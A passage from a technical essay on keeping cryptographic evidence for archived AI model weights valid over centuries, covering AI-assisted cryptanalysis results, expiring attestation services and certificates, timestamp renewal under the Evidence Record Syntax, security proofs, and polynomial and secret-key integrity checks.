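AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA developed Caliptra, an open design for a root of trust inside data-centre chips. Its second version includes hardware for ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature scheme. It is less clear when the attestation reports from Intel's, AMD's and NVIDIA's confidential-computing products will carry post-quantum signatures.

### AI systems that find attacks

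*Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (March 2026) stated that large language models could not attack the mathematics of cryptographic algorithms. That was out of date by July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks found with its model Claude Mythos Preview.

The more serious one weakened HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme that NIST had advanced to the third round of a post-quantum competition two months earlier. Other researchers had already shown that a certain symmetry in HAWK's lattices would make keys much easier to recover, but they hadn't found the symmetry, and the model did. According to The Hacker News' *Claude AI Just Cracked a Post-Quantum Test Scheme* (2026), this cut the estimated number of operations needed to attack HAWK-512, one of the versions proposed for real use, from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸. An attack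 of that size is still impractical, but Anthropic's program can recover keys for a deliberately small test version in under four hours on average.

The work took the model about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. Someone who did not specialize in lattices guided it occasionally. Anthropic's staff then needed almost a month to understand and check the method, according to *ИИ-модель Mythos обнаружила недостаток в постквантовом алгоритме HAWK* (2026) in the Russian magazine Хакер. HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme because doubling its parameters would have made it uncompetitive.

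Anthropic's other attack sped up an existing method against seven of the ten rounds of AES-128, a standard encryption algorithm, by a factor of 200 to 800. It still needs about 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, so it doesn't threaten the full cipher.

*CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) tested five models more broadly, on 191 tasks, most based on entries to NIST competitions. The models broke 14 full-strength schemes that previously had no known practical attack, or only a very slow one. Ten of these breaks exploited programming errors and two exploited gaps in the specification. Only two exposed a flaw in the design, neither of them in a hash function. In one of these, an attack on an encryption method called SpoC, the entire key could be recovered with two queries. The models' new collision attacks on hash designs worked only on deliberately weakened versions. The test did not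 include SHA-256.

The most relevant result for copy checks came in November, when Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?*, had AI agents attack reduced versions of Keccak, the design behind the SHA-3 standard. The agents found a collision for six rounds of a small version with a 160-bit digest, an open public challenge since 2011. The attack took about 2⁴⁹ operations, whereas a birthday search would take 2⁸⁰. The researchers published both messages, so anyone can check the collision in a fraction of a second.

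The full SHA-3 has 24 rounds and a much larger hidden state, so this attack is nowhere near breaking it. The low cost is more worrying. Model fees for this and twelve other results came to less than $1,000, not counting the computing needed to run the attacks. Some of the agents used open-weight models that anyone can download.

AI is also helping to design quantum attacks. In *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026), a search guided by a language model cut the number of Toffoli gates, a particularly resource-intensive quantum operation, to under a billion. Gidney and Ekerå's design needed 2.7 billion.

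Given these results, a hash function's age is a less useful guide to its future security. SHA-256 has withstood 24 years of attacks by a fairly small group of specialists, and AI agents could soon do as much work in a few months. If SHA-256 survives that, people will have better reason to trust it than they do today.

### Keys, certificates and services that expire

Attestation evidence can become useless even if nobody breaks the cryptography. EPID, Intel's original attestation method for SGX, depended on an online service that checked each chip's report and returned a signed answer. Intel's *SGX Attestation Service Utilizing EPID* records that the company shut the service down on 2 April 2025, about ten years after SGX reached the market. By then, many of the products that used it were no longer supported.

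Anyone who saved Intel's signed answers can still check the signatures, but anyone who saved only the chips' reports can no longer verify them, because only Intel's service could do that.

Intel's newer method lets customers verify reports themselves with certificates they can download and keep, so old evidence depends less on Intel. The software around it still changes, though. Intel planned to end two older versions of its certificate service in October 2025, then extended the deadline to 30 April 2026, according to Scott_R_Intel's notice in *Intel PCS API versions 2 and 3*. Intel also expects to stop updating the Windows version of its attestation software by the end of 2026, but not the Linux version.

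The verdict on an attestation report can also change over time. Intel's *SGX Attestation Technical Details* explains that owners get a grace period to update their machines after Intel fixes a flaw. Intel then starts to label unpatched machines "out of date". A report that passed in March may fail in September even though the machine hasn't changed. A verifier who looks at it years later needs to know Intel's rules at the time and which flaws people have discovered since.

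Certificates also expire. The Microsoft certificates that most PCs have used for secure boot since 2011 began to expire in June 2026. In May 2019, an expired certificate at Mozilla disabled most Firefox add-ons around the world, although the add-ons themselves were fine.

An old signature can still be genuine after its certificate expires, but it becomes harder to check because certificate authorities usually stop publishing revocations for expired certificates. If a thief stole a key in 2030 and its certificate expired in 2033, a verifier in 2060 might find no record of the theft.

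| Layer | Lifetime | What usually ends it | Effect on old evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-preimage resistance | 24 years so far for SHA-256, 34 for MD5 | A mathematical shortcut | An attacker could fit a new file to an old digest |
| Collision resistance | 12 years for MD5, 22 for SHA-1, 24 so far for SHA-256 | A mathematical shortcut | Digests recorded before the attack stay good |
| RSA and elliptic-curve signatures | Nearly 50 years so far for RSA; NIST's draft ends approval after 2035 | A large quantum computer | A forger could backdate signatures |
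| Manufacturer's root certificate | 25 years for AMD's | Expiry or a stolen key | Verifiers lose the basis for checking every chip |
| Chip's own certificate | 7 years for AMD's | Expiry, theft or revocation | Reports without a reliable date become doubtful |
| Attestation service | About 10 years for Intel's EPID service | A business decision | Nobody can check reports that only the service could verify |
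| Approved firmware version | Months to a few years | Discovery of a flaw | Earlier reports may have been false |
| Keyless signing certificate | About 10 minutes | Planned expiry | None, if the log entry survives |

In 2126, a file's digest may well still identify exactly that file. But unless someone has maintained the rest of the evidence, a signature from 2026 won't reliably show who published the file, nor will an attestation report from 2026 reliably show which machine ran it.

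## Keeping evidence valid over long periods

Cryptographic evidence can remain valid after the algorithm that produced it fails, if someone covers it with newer evidence before then. The method came from research on *timestamps*, which are statements that a file existed at a particular time.

### Linked timestamps

*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) begins with a "digital safety-deposit box". A client sends a document to a service, which records the date and keeps a copy for later comparison. This works, but the service can read the document, has to store all of it, might lose it, and could help the client by recording a false date. The first three problems mostly disappear if the client sends only a digest and the service signs it along with the date, but the service could still lie about the date.

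To prevent this, each certificate includes details of the one before it. The certificate for the *n*th request is:

Cₙ = (n, tₙ, idₙ, yₙ, Lₙ)

Here tₙ is the time, idₙ identifies the client and yₙ is the digest of the client's document. Lₙ is a link that contains the previous request's time, client and digest, along with a hash of the previous link. The service can't give a document a future date, because it doesn't yet know which requests will come just before that date. It can't backdate a document either, because later clients already hold certificates that don't include it, and making the altered chain match those certificates would require finding a hash collision.

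A doubter can ask the neighbouring clients for their certificates and follow the chain as far as they like. However, a dishonest service could prepare a false chain so long that the doubter gives up checking. Just's *Some Timestamping Protocol Failures* also demonstrates a collusion attack on the scheme.

Publishing the digests makes such cheating much harder. In *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) combine many requests in a Merkle tree and suggest printing each day's root in a newspaper advertisement, which libraries would keep on microfilm. The company Surety has run a chain of hashes since 1995, and Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020) shows its digest in *The New York Times* in 2018. A forger would have to alter newspapers in libraries around the world. A printed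 digest also doesn't depend on a signing key, so a quantum computer that could forge signatures wouldn't help the forger.

### Why renewal can't wait

A printed digest still depends on its hash function. Haber and Stornetta recognised that if the function fails, every timestamp that relied on it comes into doubt. They proposed timestamping the old certificate again with a stronger method before the function fails.

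Bayer and colleagues corrected this a year later by requiring the new timestamp to cover the document as well as the certificate. The certificate contains only the document's old digest, so if the timestamp covered the certificate alone and an attacker later found another file with that digest, the renewed certificate would fit both files.

A dated example shows how the corrected method works:

- In 2026, an archive hashes a two-terabyte model with SHA-256 and gets a timestamp on the digest.
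- In 2060, attacks on SHA-256 start to look serious. The archive hashes the whole file again with a new function, and gets a timestamp that covers the new digest and all the 2026 evidence.
- In 2070, somebody learns how to make second preimages for SHA-256.
- In 2100, a verifier receives a copy of the model and checks it against both digests.

An attacker in 2070 can make an altered file that matches the 2026 digest, but it won't match the 2060 digest, which was made with a newer hash function. If someone had swapped the file before the archive rehashed it, the 2060 digest would match the altered file, but nobody at that time could have made that file match the 2026 digest too. Only the original passes both checks, as long as the newer function remains unbroken.

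Suppose the archive misses the 2060 renewal and rehashes the file in 2075. If an intruder replaced the file with a second preimage in 2072, the new digest will match the replacement, not the original. The SHA-256 digest can't show which file is genuine, because it is the same for both. A new timestamp on the old digest would prove only that those 32 bytes existed in 2075. The archive would need other evidence, such as an untouched full copy or a digest recorded earlier with a different function.

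An insider can also damage the evidence during a renewal that happens on time. If they swap the file just before the archive rehashes it in 2060, the new digest will be that of the altered file, and the original will fail the new check. The insider still can't pass off the altered file as the original, because it doesn't match the old digest. The archive should therefore check the file against the old digest immediately before each renewal, and have several people calculate the new digest separately.

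A timestamp shows only when a file existed, so a tamperer could get a genuine 2026 timestamp for an altered model. The archive should therefore timestamp the developer's signed manifest along with the weights. Checking a copy requires a hash function with second-preimage resistance, but Buldas and Laur (2006) proved that secure timestamping doesn't require the function that shortens clients' documents to have either this property or collision resistance.

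### The Evidence Record Syntax

*Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)* (Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch, 2007) is an IETF standard for renewal. An *evidence record* holds the successive timestamps for a file or group of files. The archive builds a Merkle tree over many files and gets one timestamp for the root, so a single request can cover thousands of models.

The standard has two kinds of renewal. An archive uses *timestamp renewal* when the timestamp's signature scheme is weakening or its certificate is about to expire. The archive hashes the old timestamp and gets a new one that covers it. This involves a few kilobytes of data and doesn't require access to the models.

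*Hash-tree renewal* is necessary when the hash function behind the tree weakens. The archive chooses a new function H, and for each file D with earlier evidence E it calculates:

h′ = H(H(D) || H(E))

The archive then builds a new tree from these values and gets a timestamp for the root. To calculate H(D), it has to read every byte of the file. At one gigabyte a second, an archive with a thousand two-terabyte models would need about 23 days. That is feasible, but someone who kept only the digests can't do it. *Class ERSEvidenceRecord*, from the widely used Bouncy Castle cryptography library, accordingly has separate functions for timestamp renewal and hash renewal, and the hash renewal function takes the data as input.

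According to *Renewing cryptographic timestamps*, discussions of renewal more often concern the timestamping service's signing keys than the hash function. Anyone archiving AI models should worry at least as much about the hash function, because a missed hash renewal is harder to repair than a missed key renewal.

A verifier checks the record from the beginning. The first timestamp must contain the file's digest, and each timestamp must have been valid when the next one replaced it. Every hash renewal must cover the file and all the earlier evidence, and must be dated before the old hash function became unsafe. The most recent timestamp must still be valid on the day of the check.

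To apply these rules, the verifier needs an accurate history of when each algorithm stopped being safe. An evidence record can include this history, and Gondrom and colleagues give the example of treating SHA-1 as valid until 2010. But the timestamps don't protect that part of the record. Someone who changed 2010 to 2020 could make a late renewal look timely, so the verifier has to confirm the dates from another source.

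An algorithm may also have been broken earlier than anyone thought, if a government broke it and kept that secret. As a precaution, the standard recommends keeping at least two evidence records that use different hash functions and different timestamp services, and those services should use different signature schemes.

If an archive encrypts the weights and timestamps only the encrypted file, it can't switch to stronger encryption later without breaking the chain of evidence. With some encryption methods, a dishonest owner might also find a second key that decrypts the same file into something else. The archive can avoid both problems by also timestamping a digest of the unencrypted weights, but someone will then have to decrypt them for every hash renewal. *ELSA*, a storage design from 2018, instead gives its evidence service only commitments that reveal nothing about the data.

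### What the security proofs assume

For about 25 years, people used these methods without a thorough proof of their security. *On the Security of Long-lived Archiving Systems* (Geihs, Demirel and Buchmann) proved the Evidence Record Syntax secure in a model that let an attacker run for an unlimited time but didn't account for improvements in computers. *Long-Term Protection of Integrity and Confidentiality* (Geihs, 2018) then developed a model in which the attacker's machines improve, for instance from ordinary to quantum computers.

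His proof for signed timestamps needs three main assumptions:

- The timestamp services read their clocks correctly and sign the true time.
- Every signature scheme stays secure until the date on which verifiers stop accepting it.
- The verifier has the right public keys, revocation records and expiry dates.

Under these assumptions, the chance of a forgery is at most the sum of the chances of breaking each scheme while it was in use. With 65,536 schemes, each with a 2⁻¹²⁸ chance of being broken, the total is at most 2⁻¹¹².

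The proof for published digests assumes a trusted public record, such as a newspaper, instead of trusted services. It also needs *preimage-aware* hash functions, meaning roughly that anyone who publishes a digest must already know a file that produces it. Buldas, Geihs and Buchmann (2017), in *Long-Term Secure Time-Stamping using Preimage-Aware Hash Functions*, found that the guaranteed security of this version falls with the cube of time. In Geihs's worked case, the bound on the chance of a forgery is 2⁻¹⁰⁴ after one year and 2⁻⁸⁴ after a hundred, about a million times higher.

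Even the higher figure is tiny, but it covers only forgery within the model, and a false assumption is far more likely. Vigil, Demirel and colleagues (2016) warn that a timestamp service may not be fully trustworthy in practice. In *Universally Composable Time-Stamping Schemes with Audit*, Buldas, Laud and colleagues add an auditor who checks that the service calculated each round's digest correctly. Their proof depends on that auditor, and no proof covers an archive that fails to renew its evidence.

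### Comparing copies at a random point

Two parties with copies of a file can compare them bit by bit instead of relying on a hash function. The result is certain, but one party has to send the other the whole file, which takes about 27 minutes for two terabytes at ten gigabits a second.

They can get an almost certain answer by exchanging two short numbers. They cut each file into *n* blocks and treat the blocks as the coefficients of a polynomial:

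A(x) = a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₙ₋₁xⁿ⁻¹

The arithmetic uses a *finite field*, a number system with finitely many elements in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. The whole numbers modulo a prime are an example. After both files are fixed, the holders choose a random element *r*, each evaluates their own polynomial at *r*, and they compare the results.

If the files are identical, the results always agree. If they differ, let B(x) be the second file's polynomial. The results agree only when *r* is a root of A(x) − B(x), which is a polynomial of degree at most *n* − 1 and isn't zero everywhere. Such a polynomial has at most *n* − 1 roots, because each root lets one divide out a factor and lower the degree by one. If the field has *q* elements, then:

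chance of missing a difference ≤ (n − 1)/q < n/q

If two files have the blocks 3, 5, 2 and 3, 1, 4, the difference between their polynomials, using arithmetic modulo 11, is 4x − 2x². This is zero only at 0 and 2, so the holders would miss the difference for two of the eleven possible choices of *r*. At *r* = 3, the first file gives 3 and the second gives 9, so the holders would notice.

A two-terabyte model has 1.25 × 10¹¹ blocks of 16 bytes. In a field with about 2¹²⁸ elements, the chance of missing a difference is below 4 × 10⁻²⁸. The bound holds even against an attacker with unlimited computing power, because it comes from counting roots and does not depend on any problem being hard to solve.

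The check fails if the attacker learns *r* before the files are fixed. They could then add *r* to the first block and subtract 1 from the second. These changes cancel out at *r*, so the altered file gives the same result as the original. The holders therefore need a new random point for every comparison. If they don't trust each other, each can seal a random number in an envelope, and they can then open both and use the sum.

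A remote holder can also cheat by keeping two copies, calculating the answer from the genuine one while running the altered one, or by asking another holder for the answer. A matching answer shows only that the holder has access to the reference copy. An inspector has to read a particular machine's storage to know what is on it.

### Authentication with a secret key

Random comparison requires two copies at the same time. To check a file against its own past, its keeper can choose the random point in advance and keep it secret. Mark Wegman and Larry Carter published a method of this kind in 1981. In the polynomial version, the keeper numbers the blocks from 1, chooses two random field elements *r* and *s* as the key, and calculates a *tag*:

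t = s + a₁r + a₂r² + … + aₙrⁿ

The keeper can store the tag beside the file, where an attacker may see it. The attacker learns nothing about *r* from the tag, because for every possible *r* exactly one *s* produces the same tag. If the attacker substitutes a different file of the same length, with any tag, the forgery passes only if *r* solves a polynomial equation of degree at most *n*. The chance of this is again at most *n*/*q*, however powerful the attacker's computer.

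However, the key must stay secret for as long as the tag matters, perhaps for centuries, because anyone who learns it can make a valid tag for any file. The keeper also can't safely use the same key for two files, because subtracting one tag from the other removes *s* and leaves an equation with at most *n* solutions for *r*, which an attacker can try to solve.

Each check exposes the key to the machine that performs it, so the keeper should prepare many keys at the start and use each only once. A key is 32 bytes, so a hundred keys, enough for a check every five years for five centuries, would fit on two printed pages.

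A tag is useful evidence only to someone who trusts its keeper, because the keeper could have made a new tag for an altered file. A public signature doesn't have this drawback. If several institutions each kept their own keys and tags for the same model, a forger would have to corrupt all of the institutions.

### What to keep, and who could cheat

| Policy | What must survive | Who could still cheat |
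|---|---|---|
| Renewed timestamps | The file, the full evidence record, and an institution that never misses a renewal | A timestamp service with a false clock; anyone who breaks an algorithm secretly before a renewal |
| Digests from unrelated hash functions | The digests in a trusted place, and descriptions of the functions | Someone who breaks all the functions, or replaces the recorded digests |
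| Hash-based signature | The signature, proof of whose public key it is, and a working hash function | The signer, or a thief who copied the private key |
| Secret-key tags | The secret keys, the tags and their keeper | The keeper, or anyone who has read the keys |
| Full reference copies | The data, and equipment that can read it | Whoever controls the copy |
| Independent custodians | Several institutions, each with its own copy | Enough custodians acting together |

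An archive can record digests from two unrelated functions, such as SHA-512 and SHA3-512, with almost no extra effort. An altered file would have to match both digests to go undetected, so the pair is at least as strong as the stronger function. If the archive missed a hash renewal and only one function had failed, the other digest could still keep the evidence valid. The archive has to apply each function to the file itself. If it uses the second function only to hash the first one's digest, two files that match under the first will match under both. However, the pair isn't as strong as its combined length suggests. In 2004 Antoine Joux showed that finding a collision for both functions can take little more work than finding one for the stronger function alone.

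Hash-based signatures build on an idea from Leslie Lamport. For each of the 256 bits in a digest, the signer creates two random secrets and publishes the hash of each. To sign, they reveal the first secret if the bit is 0 and the second if it is 1. Anyone can hash the revealed secrets and compare them with the published values, and a forger would have to find a preimage to change even one bit. The signature is 8,192 bytes long, and each key can be used only once. SLH-DSA uses trees of hashes to let one public key sign many files.

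A signing key that works only once is an advantage for a reference copy, because the developer can sign the manifest and then destroy the unused secrets, leaving nothing for a thief to steal later. A dishonest developer could still copy the secrets first and sign a second manifest years later. A public timestamp on the first signature would at least show which signature came first.

Keeping a full copy of the model is a version of Haber and Stornetta's safety-deposit box. Their objections to that method have less force for an open-weight model, because its weights are already public and two terabytes fits on a single modern tape cartridge. A full copy can also replace a damaged model. Tape drives usually read only the last generation or two of cartridges, so the custodian has to move the data to newer tapes regularly and check it after every move.

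Independent custodians guard against one institution's dishonesty or collapse. They need separate staff, funding and software, and they need to operate under different governments. They can compare their copies at random to check that they match. If the copies differ, a majority shows only what most custodians hold, so an old printed digest is better evidence of which copy is the original.

Keeping files in independent archives also reduces the risk from missed renewals. Suppose an archive rehashes its files every 25 years and has a 1 per cent chance of missing each renewal. Over 500 years, it has about an 18 per cent chance of missing at least one. If two such archives fail independently, the chance that both miss at least one is about 3 per cent.

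All these policies also need software or instructions that people can still read. The rules for SHA-256 fill only a few pages, so an archive can print them with a worked example and a future programmer can write the function again. An evidence record is harder to use because the verifier needs its data format, old certificates and revocation lists. *Extensible Markup Language Evidence Record Syntax (XMLERS)* (Jerman Blazic, Saljic and Gondrom, 2011) added a second format, in XML. Running the model also requires the rest of its release and a description of its number format. Custodians should store these with the weights and run the model from time to time to check that it still works.
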